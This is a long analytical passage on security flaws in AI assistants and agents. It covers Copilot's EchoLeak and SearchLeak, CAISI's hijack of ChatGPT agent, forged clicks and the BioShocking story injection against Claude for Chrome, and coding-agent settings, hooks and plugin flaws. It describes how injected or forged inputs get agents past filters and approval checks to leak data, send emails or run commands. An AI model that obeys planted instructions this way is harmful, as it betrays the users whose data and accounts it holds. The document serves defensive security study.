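| What the victim had to do | Ask Copilot about a related subject | Click the link |
| Output protection that failed | Link filter | Conversion of answers to inert text |
| Trusted service that carried the data out | Teams | Bing |
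| Microsoft's severity score | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| US National Vulnerability Database score | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Varonis's demonstration extracted the title of an email, which is less than the "emails, files and codes" reported in headlines. But titles often contain login codes, and Varonis says the same method could reach message contents, meeting notes and indexed files. In its 4 June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft reported no exploitation and said that it had already fully mitigated the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything.

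Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical" despite its moderate score of 6.5. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that the national database scored it 7.5. SearchLeak scored below EchoLeak's 9.3 partly because it required a click, but under the CVSS formula EchoLeak would still have scored 8.2 if it had required one. The rest of the gap is because Microsoft judged that EchoLeak affected systems beyond the vulnerable component and let an attacker alter some data, and that SearchLeak did neither. Since both attacks used a second Microsoft service to steal the same kinds of data, the scores don't reliably show which was worse.

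Microsoft gave each chain a single CVE number and classed both as forms of injection. The catalogue entries do not show that the chains involved a link filter, a display fault or an image-search service.

### What changed in the year between

SearchLeak needed a click and EchoLeak didn't, but that is weak evidence that Microsoft had made Copilot harder to attack, because SearchLeak reached Copilot by a different route. The attacker's text arrived as the user's own request, so it never had to pass as harmless content in an email. A better classifier for incoming mail, or a rule that keeps external messages away from internal documents, would not have stopped it.

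Microsoft made some improvements to its defenses against the route that EchoLeak had used. Reddy and Gujral write that it began stripping certain links and images from external content and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Nothing in Varonis's account suggests that the original attack worked again.

Varonis, however, got the data out in almost the same way as Aim, using an image that loaded automatically and a trusted Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address. Ravia's June 2025 report listed the roughly 30 domains from which Copilot's page could load images, including Bing. Aim had already found two services on that list that could pass data on. The one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, worked only if the user accepted an invitation, so Aim turned to the one in Teams.

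In its July 2025 post, Microsoft said that it responds to a reported flaw by looking for variants and protecting against the general class. Its example was an earlier theft of data through images, reported by Johann Rehberger, which it had blocked deterministically. SearchLeak counts against that claim, at least for trusted services that forward requests. Microsoft may have reviewed the list and overlooked one feature of Bing, or it may have assumed that no dangerous image would survive the conversion to inert text. In either case, a year after the list became public, one of its entries could still be used to send data out.

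Varonis had already attacked Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, by putting instructions in a link, and named that attack Reprompt. Varonis writes that it was surprised the technique also worked in the enterprise product, where it expected stronger protection.

Permiso, another security company, found that text in an email could also make Copilot display a convincing but false security alert in its summary. Blocking the route by which stolen data leaves does not prevent this.

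### What Microsoft had published about its tests

Microsoft describes its testing of Copilot in two places. One is an undated security guide, in which Microsoft says that its own red team attacked the product and that it hired Casaba Security to test nine versions of Copilot across its office programs. Casaba looked for traditional vulnerabilities in the supporting infrastructure and for the ten main risks to language-model applications listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. The OWASP list includes prompt injection, so the scope covered both kinds of weakness that made up EchoLeak. Casaba says it began work in January 2024, a year before Aim's report. Microsoft says it promptly resolved the findings. It gives no success rates in the guide and directs readers to a separate portal for the assessment itself.

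The other description is in Copilot's application card, which replaced an older transparency note in February 2026. Microsoft lists "indirect jailbreak" among its risk evaluations there, alongside hateful content, violence, self-harm and others. It ran these evaluations with Copilot's safety components in place, which brings them closer to real use than a test of the bare model. The card contains no results, so it is much less informative than the system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI. By 2026 Copilot ran on models from both companies, but their prompt injection scores would not reveal a fault in Microsoft's link filter or in Bing.

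The methods in the application card would also be poorly suited to finding either flaw. Microsoft used adversarial text prompts and judged the responses, mostly with automated classifiers and language models. Copilot did well if it declined or redirected an unsafe request. In SearchLeak, the finished answer contained only inert text because the protection took effect after the data had leaked, so a judge that read only that answer could have passed it. To catch the leak, a tester would have had to open the answer in a browser and record which servers the browser contacted.

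Only the first stage of EchoLeak, the injection, was "missed" in the sense of being a known and accepted risk. Microsoft says openly that some injections will get through, and it advises developers to assume that they are inevitable. But it had built a filter and a content security policy to stop the theft that might follow, and it repaired them when they failed. According to Gruss, Microsoft's security staff called the finding "super groundbreaking for them", which suggests that they had not already weighed this risk.

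It also seems likely that Microsoft had tested for the problem, given the scope of Casaba's work. The best explanation is that EchoLeak survived tests that were less demanding than a determined attack. Casaba spread several months of work across nine versions of Copilot, while Aim's researchers told Goldman that they spent about three months reverse engineering the product, and they kept going after each safeguard stopped them. This is an inference, since Microsoft hasn't said whether anyone tried to send data along the whole path from an email to an outside server.

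SearchLeak was more likely missed because nobody tested for it. Varonis had already demonstrated the link technique on Copilot Personal, and Aim had published the list that included the route for sending data out. A tester who tried the same technique on enterprise search would have seen it work immediately.

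## ChatGPT agent: two minor flaws that became serious together

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It could browse the web in a remote browser, run code in a terminal, and read a user's email and files through connectors. Users could also log it into websites and leave it to work there. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* reports second-hand that it had four million weekly paying users at launch and fewer than one million within months.

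OpenAI, several outside security organisations and two government institutes tested ChatGPT agent around the time of its release. They tested the same product within a few months, so their results are easier to compare than those for Copilot. One of the government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found an attack that took over the agent's session about half the time.

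### Scores for the model alone

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports four prompt injection tests. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent ignored the planted instructions, so higher is better. Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, ran on GPT-4o and later on o3, a reasoning model.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 99.5% | not given | not given |
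| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The 99.5% comes from artificial examples. OpenAI based the visual-browser tests on scenarios from red-teaming, which probably makes them much harder. On both data-theft tests, ChatGPT agent did worse than Operator with o3. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, so chance may explain the difference. Still, OpenAI acknowledged that a successful injection could do more damage than in earlier products, because the agent had more tools at once, and the scores show no clear gain in resistance to offset the added risk.

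VentureBeat presented the same scores as improvements that followed red-teaming, with resistance to the two kinds of data theft rising from 75% to 78% and from 58% to 67%. The 75% and 58% scores are for Operator with GPT-4o, the weaker of the two older versions.

OpenAI states that these tests cover only the model's behaviour. It also added monitors and filters around the model, which it could update quickly in response to new attacks. The agent had to ask the user before certain actions, such as buying something or sending an email. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user stopped supervising it. OpenAI also restricted the terminal's network access to certain kinds of download and switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker couldn't extract anything from it.

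There is no published figure for how often an attack gets past all of these safeguards. OpenAI tested the confirmations and found that the agent asked first in 91% of relevant cases, and almost always before payments, changes to document permissions and high-stakes messages. But OpenAI lists that test under mistakes by the agent and doesn't mention an attacker, so the result is weak evidence that a hijacked agent would still ask.

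### Red-teaming for hijacking and for biology

OpenAI ran separate red-teaming exercises for prompt injection and biological misuse. Several cybersecurity organisations and OpenAI's own red team worked in parallel on prompt injection, and they focused mainly on injections that could steal data. OpenAI gives no counts or success rates for this work and withheld the details to avoid helping attackers.

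All the red-teaming numbers in the card come from the biological work, which focused on jailbreaking. Sixteen people with PhDs relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on the product and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of defence but not all. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found seven universal attacks, meaning jailbreaks that work across a range of harmful requests, and OpenAI patched them.

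VentureBeat merged these groups into one team of "16 PhD security researchers" who had 40 hours and found seven exploits. It also described two classifiers as part of the defence against hijacking, although both look for biological content. In OpenAI's tests, they catch 96% and 84% of the relevant content. A reader of the article would think OpenAI had published much more evidence about hijacking than it had.

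The UK AI Security Institute's work is still useful here because it covered the whole product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the work began in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute's own short statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that the work relied on non-public tools and safeguard details.

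UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some described product configurations that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. A classifier can't catch text it never receives, however well it scores on a test set, and OpenAI says this made end-to-end testing of the product especially useful.

OpenAI reports that, in the AI Security Institute's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger, and by the end an attacker developing a universal attack would probably have triggered enough warnings to get banned. This means attacks became harder, but the institute has not called any system secure. It reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

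### How CAISI took over a session

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent, which helped its team understand how the system was built. The team then attacked the released version and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, both conventional software flaws rather than flaws in the model. At first they seemed useless because of other security measures in the product's design. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this first impression to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's account attributes it to CAISI's team.

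The team then combined the two vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, CAISI's term for indirect prompt injection against an agent. The full chain got past several of the product's AI-based protections and worked about 50% of the time. An attacker could remotely control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

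CAISI also used ChatGPT agent to help find the flaws. OpenAI had rated the agent below its "High" threshold for cyber capability after tests in which it failed to break into a simulated network without being given part of the solution. Those tests measured what the agent could do largely by itself, and it was evidently more useful when specialists worked with it.

A chain can't succeed more often than any one of its steps, so the 50% figure means the hijacking worked in at least about half of CAISI's attempts. By comparison, the model failed 33% of the time in the worst of OpenAI's four tests, and CAISI's attack also had to get past the protections around the model.

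The two numbers measure different things, since OpenAI averaged over a set of attacks while CAISI developed one attack for one target. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, had already shown how much difference this can make. It describes CAISI's tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. A gap between 33% and 50% or more is therefore unsurprising and doesn't mean OpenAI scored its own tests wrongly.

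### Why separate tests would underrate the risk

Risk is roughly the chance that an attack works multiplied by the harm it does. Testing the model alone can estimate the chance fairly well if the attacks are good, but it will underestimate the harm, because a hijacked agent in a simulated environment can misuse only the tools that the testers gave it. ChatGPT agent ran in real software, with two flaws that could let an attacker who hijacked the agent take control of the session. In a simulation, the same hijacking would have counted as one more failure, or perhaps as none if the planted instructions asked for something that looked harmless.

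Averaging makes this worse because it gives minor and serious attacks equal weight. One set of five tasks in CAISI's AgentDojo experiments ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate was 57%, rising to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times.

A conventional security review has the opposite problem. Reviewers might well see how much damage the two software flaws could do, but they would also ask whether an attacker could reach them, and CAISI's specialists at first concluded that nobody could. OpenAI has not published which measures blocked attackers or how the hijacking got round them. In general, though, a hijacked agent is already inside the product's defences and acts with the user's permissions, so it can sometimes reach things that an outsider can't. A reviewer who assumes that the agent always works for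 its user will rate such flaws as minor.

If one team had reported on the model and another on the code, both reports could have been competent, but neither would have described a takeover that worked half the time. CAISI's team included specialists in cybersecurity and in AI agent security, and OpenAI credits the discovery to that combination.

It is harder to say in what sense OpenAI missed the problem. It knew that some injections would succeed and had accepted that part of the risk. It may never have found the two software flaws, or it may have found them and dismissed them, as CAISI first did. The outside red-teamers might have come close to finding the problem, but if they mainly looked for ways to steal data, they had less reason to look for a way to take over the session.

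### What early access made possible

Most outside researchers don't get the developer's help to study a product before its release. CAISI's attack worked on the version that customers used, so someone with an ordinary account might also have found it, though probably more slowly. Aim, which had no such help, took about three months to find EchoLeak.

Cooperation probably also sped up the repair, because CAISI was already working with OpenAI, whereas Aim had trouble reaching the right teams at Microsoft. The flaws may have been easier to fix than EchoLeak, too. OpenAI doesn't say what it changed, but nobody can fix a model's susceptibility to hijacking in a day, so it most likely repaired the conventional flaws and left the hijacking to address over time.

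Almost everything public about the case comes from OpenAI, which presents it as a success for voluntary cooperation. OpenAI gives no CVE numbers and doesn't say how many attempts the 50% is based on or whether anyone else had used the flaws before the fix. CAISI's own statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), confirms that it worked with the two companies to identify security issues and refers readers to their blog posts for details. An independent finder would normally have published their own account, as Aim did.

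PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that more developers signed agreements in May 2026 to let CAISI test their models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, whose original agreements date from August 2024.

### Later work on agent security

OpenAI's next substantial account of its testing, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), covers Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. It describes an automated attacker that tries an injection in a simulator, reads the agent's reasoning, and revises the attack before committing to it. This attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI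 used such attacks to retrain the model and strengthen the safeguards around it. Like David C, the company doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved.

The Atlas work would be good at finding the hijacking half of an attack chain like CAISI's. But OpenAI contrasts prompt injection with attacks on the browser's own vulnerabilities and gives no example of an attack that uses both.

By March 2026 OpenAI was putting more emphasis on limiting the damage from successful attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker: some callers will inevitably fool the worker, so the employer caps the refunds they can give. In ChatGPT, one such limit detects when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either asks the user or blocks the transfer. (OpenAI also mentions an attack that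 worked 50% of the time, but this was an email injection from other outside researchers, unrelated to CAISI's chain.) This approach fits the ChatGPT agent case better than filtering does, because it assumes that some hijackings will succeed. However, it still depends on conventional software to enforce the limits, and CAISI's attack needed flaws in that kind of software.

CAISI's later publications have mostly been about risks that come from the model itself. One of them, NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, analyzes a public competition in which attackers hijacked every model at least once. In January 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers for advice on securing agents. The notice, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), focuses on risks from the model and sets aside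 those that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication.

That division keeps the request manageable, but CAISI's own best-known finding doesn't fit it. A respondent who stayed strictly within scope would have described the hijacking and left out the two flaws that made it so serious. But CAISI also asked how risks vary with an agent's tools and surrounding software, so respondents had some room to mention such combinations.

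## Browser assistants: a flaw outside the model

In CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent, two conventional software flaws became serious only once the attacker had hijacked the model. In July 2026, Manifold Security publicly reported a flaw in Anthropic's browser assistant that an attacker could use without hijacking the model. The flaw was in ordinary code that was supposed to respond when the user clicked a button.

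The assistant, Claude for Chrome (also called Claude in Chrome), is a browser extension, a small program added to Google's browser. It opens a panel beside the current page, and from there Claude can read and click on websites where the user is already signed in. Other extensions, such as ad blockers, run in the same browser. Chrome gives each extension its own permissions, and one extension isn't supposed to be able to use another's.

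### Clicks that no user made

Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks that a user can start with a click on Anthropic's site, claude.ai. Three are practice exercises for new users, three work in DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* describes one task that finds promotional emails and clicks their unsubscribe links, and another that can modify sales leads in Salesforce.

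A script can imitate a click, so browsers label each click to show whether a person or a script made it. Claude for Chrome didn't check the label, so any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could start one of the nine tasks as if the user had asked for it.

By default, Claude asks the user before it acts, so a forged click only brings up an approval box. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs immediately. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with that setting on, according to The Hacker News (2026). The approval box is a real barrier, but it works only if users remember that they didn't start the task. The request on the screen is one of Anthropic's standard tasks, so some people would probably approve it.

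Manifold showed that an attacker could start tasks, but not that the attacker could collect the results. Claude would read the mail in its own panel, and neither TechRadar nor The Hacker News describes a way for the other extension to retrieve it. The title of Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) goes further than the demonstration. Unwanted changes to a sales database are still harmful, but a score of 9.6 looks high for what Manifold demonstrated, and Manifold set the score itself.

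Manifold also reported a weakness in how the panel decides whether to ask for approval. The panel takes this setting from the web address it opens with, and one form of the address makes it skip the approval box. A red banner warns the user, but only after the session has started. An attacker can't exploit this weakness by itself, because only Anthropic's own extension can currently create such an address, which it does for scheduled tasks. If a later bug let other software supply the address, a forged click could run a task silently even for people who had never turned on "Act without asking".

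Manifold recommends that the panel always start in the mode that asks for permission. Anthropic disagreed that the existing behavior was a vulnerability, because the extension sets the address only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. That is true of the current extension, but the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT agent had also looked harmless at first.

### A known problem that stayed open

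The main flaw Manifold found was left over from an earlier one, which the browser-security company LayerX had disclosed that spring and named ClaudeBleed. LayerX found that Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, without checking where the script came from. Another extension could use this to give Claude any instruction. CyberScoop reports that LayerX's researcher, Aviad Gispan, used the flaw to share Google Drive files with outsiders, send email as the user, and copy source code from a private GitHub repository. Anthropic told LayerX that it already knew about the problem and would fix it in the next version, but LayerX found that fix incomplete.

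In May, Anthropic restricted outside callers to the nine built-in tasks. This was a substantial improvement because an attacker could no longer write Claude's instructions, but the same extensions as before could still request those tasks.

Manifold tested version 1.0.72 and reported both of its findings on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both reports. It said that the ClaudeBleed report already covered the forged click and "remains open pending a complete fix". Anthropic marked its internal report on that problem as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July, Manifold checked version 1.0.80, eight releases later, and found the relevant code unchanged. The Hacker News unpacked the same release and confirmed this. As of 14 July, it had found no patch, CVE number or advisory from Anthropic.

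According to Manifold, one extra line of code would make the extension reject forged clicks. Anthropic may have wanted to redesign the whole boundary between the website and the extension, which would take longer. That could explain why a complete fix was slow, but not why Anthropic shipped eight releases without the one-line check. As The Hacker News points out, an outsider can't tell whether "resolved" meant that a fix was coming or that Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk.

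Anthropic says it knew about the weak boundary before LayerX reported it. Customers had less information. Krishanu Borah, writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (2026) that most companies assess a browser agent by checking its permissions, its vendor and any open CVEs. Borah argues that this approach led to two clean rounds of patches in 2026 without reducing exposure. A company that searched for open CVEs in mid-July would not have found Manifold's flaw, because the flaw had no CVE.

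Anthropic moved the extension from beta to general availability on all paid plans in late August. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) highlights the extension's built-in defences against prompt injection.

### Why the injection score does not apply

On 24 July, ten days after The Hacker News found no patch, Anthropic published the browser test in which Opus 5 with auto mode withstood every attack in 129 environments. Even if that result is accurate, it may have no bearing on Manifold's flaw.

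A forged click sends Claude a prompt through the same channel as the user's own requests. Anthropic wrote the prompt, and its wording is the same whether a person or a script clicked, so it contains no instructions from the attacker for the model to resist.

A classifier inspecting this prompt would receive the same text whether a user or a forged click started the task, so if it blocked 99% of the forged tasks, it would also block 99% of the genuine ones. Better training can't solve this. The browser's label on the click distinguishes the two cases, but the extension ignored it before the model received anything. As expected, Manifold got the same result whether the panel was running Opus, Sonnet or Fable.

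A safeguard that inspects actions has a slight advantage because it can block dangerous ones regardless of who asked for them. But the mail task is meant to open the inbox, so such a safeguard would be unlikely to block it. Asking the user works better because the user knows whether they clicked.

Anthropic's browser test and Manifold's work differed in several other ways:

| | Anthropic's browser test | Manifold's finding |
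|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | Claude Cowork | Claude for Chrome |
| Source of the attack | Content the model read while browsing | Another extension in the browser |
| What the model received | A task, plus planted instructions | A built-in task written by Anthropic |
| Main protection | Auto mode's two classifiers | The user's approval, unless switched off |
| What the tester measured | How often attacks succeeded | Whether a forged click could start a task |

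Because the software differs, a score for Cowork may not carry over to the extension, even for ordinary prompt injection. Anthropic had tested the extension against injection when it first offered a preview in August 2025. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) relays the results, in which attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to security risks, but doubted that anyone could build a safe browser agent of this kind.

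To expose the forged click, the testers would have had to run the July test in the extension instead of Cowork and install a second, hostile extension. Attacks from web pages alone would not have exposed it.

Manifold classifies the forged click as indirect prompt injection, using OWASP's list of risks. This seems wrong, since the attacker doesn't hide any instructions in content that the model reads. The classification could mislead people who see "prompt injection" in both the disclosure and the system card and assume that Anthropic's score covers the flaw. LayerX's description of ClaudeBleed as a "confused deputy" problem fits better. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of the wrong party.

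*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups Manifold's finding with three other attacks from the same ten days in July and concludes that they share one flaw. All four depend on someone having given an AI system access to valuable accounts. But a developer deciding what to test needs to separate attacks that mislead the model from attacks that bypass its judgement, because an injection score measures only the first kind.

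Ax Sharma, the Manifold researcher who found the missing check, had made a similar point about ClaudeBleed in May. In remarks published by longform.social, he said it demonstrated that watching an agent's prompts is "fundamentally insufficient".

### When a web page misleads the model

LayerX published a study of the other kind of attack on 29 June 2026, a few weeks before Manifold's findings came out. The company set up a web page framed as a game. AI browsers that visited the page treated the fiction as real and stopped applying their usual restrictions. In the demonstration, the browsers copied the user's login details and sent them to the attacker. LayerX named the technique BioShocking, after a video game in which a character has been conditioned to follow orders.

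The Hacker News' *New BioShocking Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Leaking User Credentials* (2026) describes an attack that exploits how AI browser agents read web pages, together with their access to sites where the user is signed in. The attack requires neither a malicious extension nor a conventional software bug in the browser.

eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* lists the six affected products: ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser, Fellou and Anthropic's Chrome extension. Their makers responded very differently. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, according to PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords*. Anthropic tried to patch its extension, but LayerX says the patch did not hold. TweakTown's *Security researchers trick AI browsers into revealing passwords using BioShock-inspired prompt injection* adds that Perplexity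 closed the report without acting on it and that the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied.

These replies are known mainly from the account of LayerX, which sells protection for AI use in browsers. But the basic finding is plausible. Fortune (2025) had already reported that researchers manipulated Atlas with a few words hidden in a Google Doc soon after its launch in October 2025. Brave, which makes a rival browser, had also warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to this type of attack.

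Opus 4.8's high failure rate in Anthropic's browser injection test without safeguards suggests that some hostile web pages would work against Claude. LayerX published its study before Anthropic released Opus 5, so the study doesn't contradict the later result that no injections succeeded with auto mode.

OpenAI's case is less reassuring about testing. About six months after OpenAI described its automated attacker for Atlas, LayerX got past the browser's defenses with a story about a game. The automated attacker may never have tried this approach, or it may have found a similar one that retraining did not fully block.

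The two kinds of flaw also need different repairs. A check on the click label would stop every forged click that the browser labels correctly, and a simple test could confirm that it works. For BioShocking, a developer can train the model to resist the story LayerX used, but can't be sure how it will respond to the next one. Anthropic's failure on the click check is therefore harder to excuse than its failed patch for BioShocking, because the check was routine web programming, while nobody knows how to make a model resist such stories reliably.

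### Does a malicious extension mean the browser is already lost?

The obvious defence of Claude for Chrome is that Manifold's attack works only if the victim has installed a malicious extension, so the browser is already compromised and the assistant makes things little worse. Anthropic did not give this reason for closing either report. The argument is still worth testing by asking what the extension could reach without the assistant.

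Some extensions, including many ad blockers, have permission to read and change every website. A malicious extension with that permission could already read the user's mail on Gmail's page and act there as the user, so starting one of nine fixed tasks through Claude would add almost nothing to what it could do. The defence succeeds for extensions like this and for harm within the browser.

It fails for an extension whose access is limited to claude.ai, such as one that offers to organise a user's chats. By itself, that extension could read the user's conversations with Claude and probably use any services the user had connected there. Chrome would not let it open the user's Gmail page, but it could use a forged click to start a task there. With the default setting, the user would still have to approve the task. Before Anthropic's changes in May, ClaudeBleed let such an extension do far more,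 because the extension could write the instructions itself. Gispan called this the kind of privilege escalation that Chrome's security model exists to prevent.

Assistants can also give an extension access to things outside the browser. In September 2026, the security company Forever Security showed that one extension could take over AI features in five products. It needed two common permissions, one of which ad blockers use. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) sets out what the extension gained:

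| Product | Control the AI agent | Read files on the computer | Use camera and microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Gemini Live) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Edge | Yes | No | No |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | No |

These were demonstrations, and there was no sign of real attacks. But the assistants in Chrome and Comet gave the extension abilities it didn't have before. An ordinary extension can't freely read a user's files or turn on the camera, even if it has access to every website.

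The clearest example came in November from Gal Weizman, a researcher at the same company. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on their computer. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* reports that an extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, or on a different one signed into the same Claude account. A malicious extension that had already compromised someone's browser at home could therefore also reach their uncompromised laptop at work.

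Anthropic is retiring Dispatch. Weizman argues that other Claude features, including Claude Code Remote Control, have the same underlying weakness because they also let a website direct an agent on the user's machine. Forever Security offers products in this area, and its demonstration is stronger evidence than its broader warning.

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026 and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July, even though exploiting either one requires a malicious extension. Both flaws have CVE numbers. The Chrome flaw has a severity score of 8.8 and the Edge flaw 4.2, partly because the Chrome flaw exposed files, the camera and the microphone. Manifold gave its own finding a 7.7, although it only lets an attacker start one of nine tasks, with an approval box in the way. That score is hard to reconcile with a 4.2 for controlling Edge's agent. Either Manifold scored its finding generously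 or Microsoft scored its own flaw too low.

The defence is more persuasive about how many people are at risk. An attacker who uses a web page, as LayerX did, can target anyone whose agent visits it, while Manifold's attacker must first get an extension into the victim's browser. However, earlier in 2026 Anthropic patched a separate flaw in Claude for Chrome that had let any website silently send it prompts, without the attacker having to install an extension.

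## Coding agents: files, settings and tools as a way in

Coding agents write, test and repair software on a programmer's own computer. They often use files from strangers, because programmers routinely copy, or "clone", repositories (a project's files and their history) that other people have published. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes the old convention of looking inside a project before running it. Some coding agents break this convention by acting on a project's contents when the programmer has only opened it.

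As with browser assistants, some of the resulting flaws depend on misleading the model and others bypass it. From July 2025 to September 2026, outside researchers reported both kinds in products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cursor, among others.

### What an agent takes from a project

The model has to read a project's source code, comments and documentation to do its job, and it may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in them.

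A project can also contain settings for the harness, which is ordinary software and applies them without involving the model. Claude Code reads one such settings file so that everyone on a team has the same configuration. The file can include "hooks", commands that run automatically at fixed moments, such as the start of a session. Anthropic introduced hooks so that certain steps would always happen regardless of the model's output, which means the model can't block a malicious hook either.

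Many projects also include a text file of instructions for agents, which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex treat as standing guidance. The model may give this file more weight than an ordinary document, even though a stranger may have written it. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, the security company Novee used such files to plant lasting instructions in Codex workflows. In response, OpenAI tightened the workflows and documented the file as an untrusted input.

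The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An "MCP server" is a program that gives an agent a function, such as searching a database. Despite the name, it often runs on the programmer's own machine, with all of the programmer's permissions. A project can list the servers it needs, and the agent then starts them. The results a server returns are added to the model's input and can contain planted instructions. But starting the server already runs its code, before the model makes any request.

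Agents also rely on material from outside the project. They install plugins from online marketplaces and read llms.txt files, in which website owners tell AI tools how to use a site or install a product.

### Settings that took effect too early

When a programmer first opens a folder in Claude Code, the program asks whether they trust it. The security company Check Point found three ways for a project's settings to do harm before the programmer had knowingly agreed to anything. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, give the dates:

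| What the project's settings could do | When it happened | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands through hooks | After the user accepted the folder, with no further question | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| Approve the project's own MCP servers and so run commands | Before the user could read the question | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
| Redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker, exposing the user's API key | Before the user answered | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 |

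An API key is a credential that a service uses to identify and bill a customer. A stolen key could expose a team's shared files, so this flaw could affect more people than the two flaws that compromised a single computer.

The model had no part in the initial attack in any of the three cases. Anthropic responded to the hooks report by adding a clearer warning. It then made MCP servers wait for the user's approval, and later delayed all network requests until the user had accepted the folder. Check Point published its account on 25 February 2026, after Anthropic had made all three fixes.

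A similar flaw followed in March, when a project's settings could make Claude Code skip the trust question. In *TrustFall*, a report that the security company Adversa AI published on 7 May 2026, Utevsky counts three patches in six months for dangerous settings supplied by a project. Utevsky complains that Anthropic fixed each setting separately and never reviewed the general practice of accepting such settings from a stranger's files. Outsiders can't know what Anthropic reviewed, but the series of similar flaws suggests that any review was incomplete.

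Cursor, a rival product, had the same problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a flaw that Manifold reported on 20 July 2026. A project could run any command before Cursor's command-line agent asked the user whether to trust it. The command ran outside the sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain damage, even when the user had turned it on. Cursor fixed the early execution in three days, then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory.

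### A reviewed plugin that could change

Plugin marketplaces have their own protection against malicious code. A reviewer checks one version of a plugin, and the marketplace "pins" it by recording an identifier for that version. The agent should then install only the reviewed version, even if the plugin's owner later changes the code.

On 17 September 2026, the startup AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not enforce this. Each agent requested the pinned version but never checked that it had received that version. Somebody who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would install it and report success. The user only had to have the plugin installed, and the new code would run with the user's permissions.

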